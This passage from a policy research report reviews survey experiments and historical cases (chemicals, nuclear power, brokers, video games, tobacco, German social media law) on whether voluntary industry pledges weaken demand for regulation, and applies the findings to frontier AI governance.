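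### How far support fell

The Audubon affiliates' support for the strict laws averaged 69 before they read about any voluntary action. It fell by 20 points when all firms made a deep promise and by 14 when all firms made a shallow one. When only half the firms took part, it fell by 3 points for a deep promise and 2 for a shallow one. A deep promise by the whole industry therefore left these committed environmentalists' support at 49, about the same as the general public's before hearing of any promise.

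Public support for regulation started at 50 and fell by 10 to 11 points when all firms took part, whether the promise was deep or shallow. Officials' support started at 39 and fell by 11 points for a deep promise and 9 for a shallow one.

A fall in support doesn't prove that companies fooled anyone. If every fishing company leaves 40 percent of the tuna's waters alone, a ban on sales is less necessary, and a sensible person might stop asking for it. But if that explained the fall, a promise half as large should have had a much smaller effect. It had practically the same effect among the public, about four fifths of the effect among officials, and 70 percent of the effect among activists.

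Part of the explanation is that each question gave only one of the two figures. Someone who reads that all drinks companies will use 30 percent recycled plastic can't tell whether that is a lot. Most companies used much less than 10 percent, so the promise Malhotra and colleagues classed as shallow would still have been a real change for many of them. Voters usually have the same problem with AI pledges. A promise to test models before release could mean months of work by outside experts or an afternoon's work by the developer, and a short news report is unlikely to make clear which.

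One weakness of the method is that people may change an answer just because they are asked twice. Malhotra and colleagues ran separate tests for this. The small falls in the half-industry scenarios are also evidence against this explanation, since people reacting only to the repeated question should have changed their answers there too. However, those scenarios told respondents that the other companies were doing nothing. News coverage of a voluntary accord usually lists who signed and may not mention who stayed out, so the difference between a full and a partial scheme is probably less obvious to real voters than it was in the survey.

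### The price of one hold-out

With officials, Malhotra and colleagues also tried several levels of participation between half the industry and all of it.

| Share of firms taking part | Fall in officials' support for the law |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1 point |
| 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 8 points |
| 100% | 13 points |

Raising participation from 75 to 95 percent of firms gained the industry 3 points, while raising it from 95 to 100 percent gained 5, with a quarter as many additional firms. In an industry of twenty firms, 95 percent participation means that one firm has refused to join, and the other nineteen lose well over a third of the political benefit. Frontier AI has fewer large developers, so one refusal matters more. If five out of six took part, or 83 percent, linear interpolation between the figures for 75 and 95 percent gives a fall of about 6 points, roughly half of what full participation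 would achieve. Fewer than a thousand officials answered in each sample, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

Officials have good reason to treat the last firm to sign a code differently from the others. They may want a law mainly to deal with the company that won't behave, and a code doesn't constrain a company that hasn't signed it. Once every company has signed, there seems to be no one left who needs the law.

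This gives a reluctant firm a lot of bargaining power, because the others need its signature. Since the public and officials hardly notice how much a code requires, the easiest way to get it is to weaken the code until the firm agrees. Trying to include everyone may therefore make a voluntary scheme weaker but more effective against legislation. A legislator who wants a law needs only one significant company to stay out and people to know about it. Publicity matters because the officials in the experiment knew the exact share of firms taking part, whereas a voter who hears that six AI companies have signed an accord may well assume that they are the whole industry.

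### When company action increases support for a law

By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that company announcements can increase support for legislation, with effects that depend on people's political orientation. They wanted to know whether activists who pressure companies because Congress is slow make a later law harder to pass when they succeed. A company's change of policy might lead the public to conclude that the private sector is managing the problem, or it might draw attention to the problem and convince people that it needs a law. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators use corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

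The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given that people were judging different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had already adopted, in areas such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. If a large restaurant chain has switched to cage-free eggs, a law requiring them looks affordable, and people who had never considered the welfare of hens learn that it is an issue. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than anything the companies had promised. When a company labels genetically modified food, it gives people no reason to think a ban on such food would be cheap, and it offers them a milder remedy.

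If this explanation is right, the same voluntary action could increase support for a law that copies it and reduce support for a law that goes further. Neither experiment tested both kinds of law together, so this remains a conjecture. If it holds for AI, published safety frameworks would make voters more willing to require every developer to publish one and less willing to support licensing or a limit on how powerful models can become, so self-regulation would mostly weaken legislation rather than prevent it.

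### What happens when someone exposes a weak scheme

Critics of self-regulation often hope that exposing empty promises will revive demand for law. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested this in an experiment on 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age in late 2019. Greenwashing means making a business look more environmentally friendly than it is. Half the experiment concerned supermarkets and plastic packaging, and the other half car importers and electric cars.

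Kolcava randomly assigned people to read one of three kinds of text. The first was a neutral description of a parliamentary procedure. The second described voluntary measures, such as a promise by retailers to cut plastic packaging by 12,000 tonnes, almost 5 percent of all Swiss household plastic waste. The third was the same as the second, followed by a text styled as a magazine article attacking the companies. In the supermarket version, the article said that making paper packaging takes more water, energy and chemicals than making plastic, so the switch gave shoppers a clear conscience but did nothing for the environment.

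The attack damaged the companies' reputation but did not significantly change support for new laws. People who read it rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who read the neutral text, and were 0.48 points more inclined to say that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest. Compared with people who read only about the voluntary measures, they were 0.16 points more supportive of compulsory public reporting, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They were no more supportive of a law to reduce the use of plastic or of petrol and diesel cars.

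Kolcava concludes that public opinion poses little threat to a broad but shallow scheme, even after someone exposes it. That may be too strong. In both industries, reading about the voluntary measures had not significantly reduced support for law, so exposing them could restore little. Readers thought the companies were making more of an effort but did not think the measures worked any better. A fairer test would expose a scheme that had clearly reduced support for law.

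The scheme's failure to reduce support is still informative. Malhotra and colleagues asked people to suppose that every company had taken a definite step, whereas Kolcava's text reported companies' claims about their own efforts, some about the future, which readers could doubt. The issues were also familiar, so many participants had probably already made up their minds. Before the experiment, 88 percent had placed cars' greenhouse gas emissions or plastic waste among the three most important environmental issues in Swiss politics. Support for a law on plastic was already high, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 3.8 for cars, which left less room for it to rise.

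Some people reacted to the attack without wanting a law. In the supermarket version, they assigned consumers 0.42 points more responsibility, perhaps because shoppers can respond to a dishonest supermarket by buying less plastic. Consumers mostly have no similar response to the severe risks of frontier AI, since someone who switches to a different chatbot is no safer if another company's model helps to cause a disaster. Exposing a weak AI pledge might therefore increase demand for law more than exposing a weak plastics pledge did. Kolcava raises a similar possibility about industries that sell less directly to consumers, where people have less control through what they buy.

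The averages also hide opposite reactions. People on the left, and people who cared strongly about the environment, tended to become less supportive of law after reading about voluntary measures, which resembles the large falls among the Audubon affiliates. People on the right tended to become slightly more supportive, though not by enough to rule out chance, and the attack raised their support further. Kolcava did not randomize political orientation, so other differences between the groups could explain this. But the result fits with Dana and Nadler's finding that the effect depends on political orientation, and it suggests that a voluntary scheme may most reduce support for law among the people who would otherwise lead a campaign for it.

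Kolcava's reasoning comes from a framework he developed with Rudolph and Bernauer, in which people want more law when they think much of the problem remains unsolved and expect further action to be cheap. Voluntary action reduces that demand because it shrinks the problem and because companies make the cheapest changes first, leaving the expensive ones. The car experiment gave slight evidence of the effect on expected cost, where people who read the attack on importers rated the cost of regulation to consumers 0.31 points lower, presumably because importers who had done little still had easy changes available.

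*Voluntary Business Initiatives Can Reduce Public Pressure for Regulating Firm Behaviour Abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) presented the framework and found that voluntary initiatives can reduce demand for law. People handle plastic packaging every day but have little direct experience of how companies behave in other countries. It seems reasonable that a promise would have more influence where people have less to check it against, and AI safety testing is more like companies' behaviour abroad than like packaging.

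Druckman and Valdes' *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (2019) examines how campaigns against companies can also affect legislators directly. In the opinion experiments, the participants most like lawmakers are the officials in Malhotra and colleagues' samples. Their support for regulation fell about as much as the public's, so expertise in government does not seem to keep people from being satisfied by a modest promise.

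### Who people want to write the rules for AI

Surveys on AI regulation mostly ask whether people prefer government rules or company rules. People in the United States fairly consistently prefer government rules, but by how much depends a great deal on the question.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from government or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally.

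People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose a proposal from government than one from technology firms. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference overall. The advantage for government was 3 to 4 points larger in the second and third sets of choices than in the first, so it may be quite weak when people first see the question.

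The gap was much larger in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. Voters aged 18 to 34 were less certain, with 50 percent choosing required review. Support for government-led standards was similar among Democrats (67 percent) and Republicans (61 percent).

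One reason for the difference is that Lundgren and Tallberg stated each proposal's purpose separately, so people could choose company rules explicitly meant to keep them safe. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, many respondents probably rejected company-led standards because they assumed these would be weaker. The comparison suggests that people care more about whether rules protect them than about who writes them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's predictions, every proposal aimed at safety ranked above every proposal aimed at innovation, whoever had developed it. Industry might therefore be able to satisfy the public with its own rules, provided people believe the rules are about safety.

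People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred government over firms more strongly than people with none of these characteristics did, by almost 9 points. Their preference for safety over innovation was weaker by about the same amount. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to the first group, so they may be harder to satisfy with company-written rules than the public is, but also less worried about safety.

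Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19. It found that 43 percent thought regulations proposed by AI companies were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were meant mainly to protect the public, and 15 percent saw both motives equally. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49 percent wanted the government to have the final say and 16 percent the company. Eighty-nine percent would require companies to publish safety test results, and the same share would require independent review before the most powerful systems are deployed. Eighty percent would let the federal government block a risky system.

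This scepticism may not translate into demand for a law. In Kolcava's experiment, the Swiss participants became considerably more suspicious of companies but not much more interested in a law. A third of Verasight's respondents also said they did not know enough to judge the companies' proposals, and a well-publicised pledge may still persuade them.

### Why high support does not settle the question

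Such polls cannot show that voluntary commitments have failed to satisfy the public, as supporters of regulation sometimes claim, because they measure support after three years of commitments and nobody knows what support would have been without them. The AI Policy Institute found 71 percent in favour of compulsory safety testing before release. Support might have been 85 percent if no company had ever promised anything, or it might have been 71 percent anyway, and a single poll cannot distinguish between the two.

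Earlier surveys do not show how a pledge would affect support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used answers from 1,099 US adults in May to July 2023 to examine whether trust in AI companies and government predicted support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. A link between trust and support at one time could reflect the many other ways in which people who distrust companies may differ from everyone else. Comparing the 2023 answers with those from 2026 would not help much either, because AI changed so much in between.

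The AI Policy Institute's own results show that support for a strict measure can depend heavily on the alternative. Given a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. Only 38 percent chose it when the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and other requirements. Similarly, 63 percent preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred it to mandatory standards.

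The milder alternative in these questions was a law, so they don't show that a voluntary promise would have the same effect. A comparison of two other questions comes closer to testing that. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24. Support for the government option was 16 points lower when the alternative was company-led standards instead of no regulation, a difference within the range that Malhotra and colleagues found for environmental schemes. But the first question also described the standards as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, which no doubt made them more attractive, and its no-regulation option held users responsible for any illegal activity. The 16-point difference is therefore weak evidence that company standards can reduce support for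 law, and the true effect could be much smaller.

Even a fall of that size might not matter much for the most popular AI proposals. In the environmental experiments, support fell 10 points from 50, to below the middle of the scale. A proposal that starts with 80 percent support can lose 10 or 15 points and keep a large majority. Voluntary action is more likely to be decisive for a measure on which opinion is closely divided, such as a ban, than for a popular one, such as compulsory testing.

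Majority support is also a poor measure of how hard people will push for a law, because telling a pollster that one supports safety testing takes far less effort than campaigning for it. After a pledge, nearly all of the 89 percent who favoured publishing test results in Verasight's survey could still favour it, but the most committed of them could decide it was no longer urgent. The share who strongly support a law, 55 percent in this case, is probably a better guide than the total, and what activists do with their time and money would be better still. Audubon affiliates are the kind of people who write to Congress, so the 20-point fall among them is Malhotra and colleagues' most worrying result for supporters of regulation.

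The most direct test would be to tell a random half of a sample about AI companies' voluntary commitments and compare the two halves' support for law. A limited search found no such experiment, though one would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could describe the White House accord of September 2026 and vary whether all major developers had signed or one had refused, and whether the companies had promised outside audits or only internal tests. They could also tell some participants that an employee had publicly contradicted the company. They should ask about at least two laws, one that makes the companies' promises compulsory and one that goes well beyond them, because Dana and Nadler's results suggest that support for the two could move in opposite directions.

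Repeating the June polls would be a weaker substitute. Both took place more than three months before the accord, so they provide a rough baseline. But Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls from the industry's leaders to slow down also came in September, so a change in opinion since June could be due to either of these or to the accord.

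## The records of chemicals, nuclear power, finance and entertainment

Unlike surveys, which measure what people think of a law, the records of older industries show what firms, inspectors and legislatures did. Some of the best data come from US chemical plants, because manufacturers have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987, and the EPA publishes the figures.

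### Toxic releases and the threat of law

Maxwell and colleagues used these reports to test their deterrence model. For each US state from 1987 to 1992, they compared releases of seventeen toxic chemicals with the value of goods shipped by the industries that emit them most. They used membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a proxy for the threat of regulation, which they had no direct measure of. They reasoned that people who have already organised can campaign more easily. Because pollution might itself affect membership, they used the membership predicted from features of each state such as education and voting.

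Total releases fell by 40 percent, and releases per dollar of goods fell more in states with higher membership. In the 1998 version of the study, each additional member per thousand residents was associated with a further cut equal to about 11 percent of the average release rate. The average state had just over two members per thousand residents.

This supports the claim that firms restrain themselves more when a law is more likely. It is weaker evidence that restraint prevented laws, because Maxwell and colleagues did not count failed bills, and environmental groups can also press firms through lawsuits and boycotts. In 1990, in the middle of the period, Congress also passed a major law requiring the EPA to set technology standards for toxic air pollutants, so some firms may have been preparing for rules they expected rather than trying to avoid them.

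In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of seventeen chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Its 33/50 programme relied on voluntary commitments to a government, much like the White House pledges on AI. Companies were free to go back on their commitments, according to *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* in *Resources*, and the EPA said it would not treat participants more leniently. The EPA invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined.

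Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that regulators did treat participants more gently. They followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995, adjusting for factors such as company size, past pollution and local conditions. By 1995, joining had cut the number of inspections at a plant by 37 percent in one statistical model, and the chance of any inspection in a given year by 26 percent in another. The chance of an enforcement action was 44 percent lower. Firms that had recently faced enforcement were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, which suggests they expected some relief.

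These estimates depend heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the average number of inspections rose by almost the same amount at participants' plants as at others. Innes and Sam think this is because participants were much larger, and inspectors were paying more attention to large firms in those years.

The benefit to the public is also unclear. Innes and Sam credit the programme with cutting participants' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. They report that an earlier study put the effect below 19 percent, and that another found none after allowing for the general trend. Officials may therefore have relaxed enforcement in exchange for cuts that would have happened anyway. Relaxing enforcement isn't the same as forestalling regulation, since the law itself didn't change, but it is a case of officials rewarding a promise that nobody could enforce.

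### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It listed more than a hundred management practices but set no pollution standard that firms had to meet. Companies graded themselves, and one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A decade after introducing the code, the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

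In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. They found no sign that membership helped. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to belong, and after joining, firms improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with its own record, partly because few firms joined or left after 1990.

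*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to account for firms choosing whether to join the programme. If local pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join, its plant in Louisiana also enters, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the programme gives a better estimate of its effect. In the final version of the study, which covered 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. An earlier draft found no change in most tests and increases of 7 to 9 percent in several, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found an average benefit.

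Responsible Care was thus broad and shallow, the kind of scheme that critics of self-regulation worry about. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a researcher who concluded from the association's confidential documents that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Yet it did not stop Congress from regulating the industry in 1990. According to Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, the industry drafted the programme while legislators were debating amendments to the Clean Air Act, and it had much in common with a section that Congress then passed. That section made companies list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident might happen and write a plan to prevent one.

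The industry may have done better at forestalling regulation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In June 2002 the association adopted a security code for its members' plants. A month later a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on plant security, but the industry lobbied against it and the full Senate never voted on it. Congress passed a narrower law in 2006. Reluctant senators could cite the code as a reason not to act, though the lobbying alone might have been enough to stop the bill.

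Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider dangerous. Those industries are also the most likely to face new laws, so simple comparisons between industries tend to understate how much the codes delay legislation.

### Why united industries often lose

In a study of US lawmaking since the Second World War, *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) found that when business as a whole took one side, it lost unless the public agreed with it. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if unity removed the demand for law, because business would then win most often when it was united.

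Smith's explanation is that the issues that unite business, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most news coverage, so voters learn what is at stake and can punish representatives who ignore them. Wilson (2001), in *American Business and Political Power*, a review of the book, adds that labour unions and public interest groups organise against a united business lobby. Business does better on technical questions that attract no serious opposition, and most issues are of this kind. Hart (2003) notes that they typically concern a few firms or even one.

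A threat big enough to unite business is usually big enough to attract voters' attention, and the voters' opinion, not the unity, then causes these defeats. This counts against the simple claim that an industry escapes regulation by uniting. To forestall regulation, a voluntary scheme would have to change public opinion or keep the subject out of the news. Smith thinks business can change public opinion, partly by funding think tanks, but Wilson doubts that the statistics can support that conclusion, because public opinion and media influence are both hard to measure.

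Smith studied business as a whole, whereas frontier AI developers are a handful of companies, and their customers in banking or medicine may want different rules. Still, AI safety now gets enough coverage that developers who jointly opposed any law would probably face the public opposition Smith describes. They would have an easier time influencing the details, such as which tests a law requires and who may see the results, so they could fail to prevent a law and still write much of it.

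### Germany's shelved energy tax

In the early 1990s the German government was considering an energy tax and a rule that would have made factories reuse their waste heat. In March 1995 the main industrial associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20 percent by 2005, compared with 1987. The government put both measures aside. Critics objected that companies would have achieved nearly as much anyway, especially since outdated East German factories were closing. A year later the associations moved the baseline year to 1990 and agreed to let an economic research institute monitor progress.

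Maxwell and colleagues note that European agreements of this kind often come with a clear threat of regulation if firms miss their targets. In Germany the threat returned with the 1998 election, which brought Social Democrats and Greens to power. The waste heat rule never took effect, but an energy tax began in April 1999, with manufacturers at first paying only a fifth of the new rates.

The declaration appears to have delayed the tax and then weakened it, though the old government was divided about a national tax and might not have passed one in 1995 anyway. Another obvious cause of the discount was the fear that exporters would lose business to countries without the tax. The waste heat rule is probably a better example of forestalling, because the government had already drafted it.

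### Nuclear operators and a regulator that could close them

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, US nuclear utilities expected much stricter regulation. By the end of that year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect and grade every plant, and the utilities' chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

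The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the most admired case of industry self-regulation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation, where it credits industry consortia with a key role in improving safety. According to King and Lenox, INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not because it had fewer members, government regulation limited competition among them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a utility that ignored INPO's advice. INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

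The NRC imposed a long list of new requirements after the accident despite INPO's work, but INPO did delay a rule on the training of nuclear workers. A 1982 law told the NRC to act on training. In 1985 the NRC decided that INPO's accreditation of training programmes was good enough and issued only a policy statement. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993, and utilities could comply by keeping their INPO accreditation.

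The training rule is unusually clear evidence that self-regulation can delay government regulation, because the commission gave the industry's programme as its reason for waiting. It also shows that a scheme can forestall regulation by being good, as Gavoor expects. The eight-year delay may have done the public little harm if the training was as good as the commission believed.

### Stockbrokers under federal supervision

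The New York Stock Exchange disciplined its own members long before the federal government regulated it, and after the crash of 1929 it argued that this was sufficient. Congress disagreed and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, but left the exchanges to do much of the day-to-day policing under the agency's oversight. A 1938 law extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William O. Douglas, who then chaired the SEC, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

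So private self-regulation failed to prevent a law, but the law created a supervised form of self-regulation that has lasted for almost ninety years. It took the place of a federal agency that would have policed every broker directly. FINRA, which some people now want to copy for AI, took over in 2007 when NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

There is good evidence that these bodies have been lenient. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to supervise those dealers and made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement.

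Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru later examined the records of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar advisers, but it evidently left many repeat offenders in business.

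It is harder to say whether a government agency would have been stricter. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years despite detailed warnings. But the SEC could correct NASD in 1996 because it had the legal power to inspect and punish NASD, while nobody had that power over the Chemical Manufacturers Association.

### Ratings for games and films

In December 1993 two US senators, Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl, held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings. Publishers across the industry responded quickly, setting up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994. The bill went no further, and three decades later there is still no federal law on game ratings. Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to fully supporting the first answer.

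The ratings became effective because console makers and large shops would not accept unrated games. Shops were slower to stop selling adult games to children. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission sent teenagers to try to buy games rated for ages 17 and over, and 85 percent succeeded. The commission repeated the test and published the results, and by 2013 13 percent succeeded.

Courts are part of the reason no law bans selling violent video games to children. The industry's ratings may have satisfied Congress, but several states still passed such bans. Judges struck them down as violations of free speech, and the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2011. Without the First Amendment, the industry would have faced a patchwork of state rules.

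Hollywood had a similar experience with weaker legal protection. The studios adopted a moral code in 1930 but largely ignored it until 1934, when Catholic groups threatened boycotts. The studios then agreed to fine any member of their trade association that released a film without the code office's approval. They owned many of the best cinemas, so an unapproved film had few places to play. Even so, state censorship boards survived for decades. The code declined after the studios had to sell their cinemas and could no longer keep unapproved films out of them.

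### When a tobacco company broke ranks

For forty years the big US cigarette companies jointly denied that science had proved smoking harmful. In March 1996 Liggett, the smallest of them with about 2 percent of the market, settled lawsuits that the others were still fighting. A year later it admitted that cigarettes cause cancer and are addictive, and it gave state governments internal documents about the industry. In June 1997 its larger rivals agreed to a $368.5 billion settlement.

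The order of events makes it unlikely that Liggett started the process. Mississippi sued the industry in May 1994, the same year that documents from another company leaked. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed rules on cigarettes in August 1995, seven months before Liggett's first settlement. Liggett was financially weak and could not survive a large defeat in court, so the pressure on the industry led Liggett to break with the other companies. This added to the pressure, because documents and a confession are much stronger evidence than an opponent's accusation.

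Even then, Congress took years to pass a statute. The 1997 settlement needed its approval, and the resulting bill failed in the Senate in 1998 after the companies turned against it and paid for a large advertising campaign. Later that year 46 states settled for $206 billion and some limits on marketing. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and Congress did not grant that authority until 2009. By then Philip Morris, the market leader, had supported FDA regulation for years while its main rivals opposed it. Its break with the industry may have done more for the statute than Liggett's, since Congress could not dismiss Philip Morris as desperate.

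DuPont's break with the other producers of chlorofluorocarbons followed a similar sequence. The company endorsed international limits in September 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol but after they had begun working towards a treaty. In March 1988, after scientists reported new losses of ozone, it announced that it would stop making the chemicals. In 1990, governments agreed on a full phase-out. In both industries, the threat of regulation came before the split, and the split made strict rules easier to adopt.

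### What makes a substitute last

| Scheme | What a firm risks by refusing | Who checks | What happened to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Membership of the trade association | The firm itself, until 2002 | Similar duties passed in 1990 |
| German climate declaration | Nothing directly | A research institute, from 1996 | Energy tax from 1999, with a discount for industry |
| INPO | Higher insurance costs and the regulator's attention | INPO and the NRC | Training rule delayed until 1993 |
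| Supervision of stockbrokers | The right to do business | The industry body and the SEC | Arrangement still in place |
| Video-game ratings | Access to consoles and large shops | The ratings board, with test purchases by a federal agency | No federal law |

The threat of government action has to continue after an industry makes its promise, or firms can relax. INPO and the brokers' associations faced permanent agencies that could act without waiting for a new majority in the legislature. The threat to the German associations depended on who won elections, and they might have delayed the tax much longer if the 1998 vote had gone differently.

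The power to expel members matters only if outsiders lose something valuable. A chemical company could leave its trade association and go on selling chemicals. King and Lenox also note that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. AI developers are currently as free to leave an industry scheme as chemical companies were, unlike brokerages. That could change if insurers, cloud providers or large customers refused to deal with developers that had left, much as game shops refused to stock unrated games.

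King and Lenox conclude that penalties probably need to come from informed outsiders, who have no interest in protecting a member or harming a rival. But outsiders have difficulty getting the information they need. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required every large plant to report its emissions, and they warn that in many industries such a study would be almost impossible. There is no comparable public record of how AI models behave in their developers' internal tests.

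Customers can partly replace inspectors when they can see the harm for themselves. A parent who watches a child play a game can tell whether the rating was reasonable. Someone living near a chemical plant can't judge its emissions by looking, and smokers had no way to know what cigarette companies had learned in private. AI users notice when a chatbot is abusive or gives a child bad advice, but they can't tell whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon.

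A weak scheme whose harm is hidden may survive for years because nobody can show that it is failing, and then collapse after an accident or a leak, as the tobacco companies' united front did after four decades. Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in that it has few firms and an accident at one could damage them all. But nuclear utilities had little reason to compete on speed, and a regulator could shut them down.

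## Social media platforms: voluntary codes, leaked documents and the laws that followed

The same few social media companies made similar promises in Germany, across the European Union and in the United States. Those promises alone can't explain why the laws that followed were so different. Several of these companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, now also develop advanced AI.

### A German promise and its test

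In 2015, as racist posts about refugees spread on German social media, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, formed the Task Force against illegal online hate speech with Facebook, Google and Twitter. In the task force's *Together against Hate Speech* (2015), the companies agreed to review most reported posts within 24 hours and remove the illegal ones. Maas made this sound stricter, leaving out "most" when he announced that they would remove illegal content "within 24 hours" (*Germany says internet giants to crack down on hate speech*, 2015).

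Two ministries then paid jugendschutz.net, a youth protection organisation, to check whether the companies kept their word. Its staff searched by hand for criminal posts, such as Holocaust denial, and reported them from ordinary user accounts. If a post was still online a week later, they reported it again through a channel for trusted organisations, where one existed, and finally by email to a contact at the company. *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2016) reports the results for 622 posts, and a second report of the same title (2017) covers 540.

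| Company | Removed after an ordinary user's report, summer 2016 | The same, early 2017 | Removed after all reports and emails, 2016 | The same, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 46% | 39% | 91% | 93% |
| YouTube | 10% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Twitter | 1% | 1% | 82% | 100% |

The companies removed nearly everything once a known organisation had contacted them directly, so they could evidently recognise illegal posts. They removed posts reported by ordinary users much less often. An inspector who always announced the inspection would have seen only the results in the two right-hand columns and concluded that the pledge was working.

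Maas used the tests to press the companies. DW's *German Justice Minister tells Facebook to curb hate speech* (2016) reports that in July 2016 he accused Facebook of failing to keep the agreement. *Germany: Clock ticking for Facebook to act over hate speech* (2016) reports that in November he said the checks would continue until March and threatened legal measures if removal rates stayed low. In May 2017 the governing parties introduced a bill in the Bundestag, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017). In it they acknowledged that the pledges had brought initial improvements but called these insufficient, citing the 2017 removal rates for ordinary users' reports.

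YouTube had largely kept its promise by then but came under the same law as Twitter, which had not. This matches the version of the deterrence model in which the public judges an industry by its least careful firm. It also suggests that a company gains little politically from improving if its competitors don't.

Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act on June 30, 2017, eighteen months after the pledge. The law, formally the Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), required networks with at least two million registered users in Germany to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to report every six months on how they handled them. Companies faced fines of up to 50 million euros for failing to run a proper complaints system.

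The final law was milder than the bill. Companies had to report every six months instead of every quarter, and they no longer had to find and remove every copy of an illegal post. They could also send difficult cases to an industry body that the government had recognised, if they agreed to accept its decision. Some critics feared that this supervised self-regulation would be too soft, according to Fortune's *Germany’s New Law Is a Milestone for Social Media Regulation in Europe* (2017). In 2020 the government recognised one such body, FSM, which had sat on the original task force.

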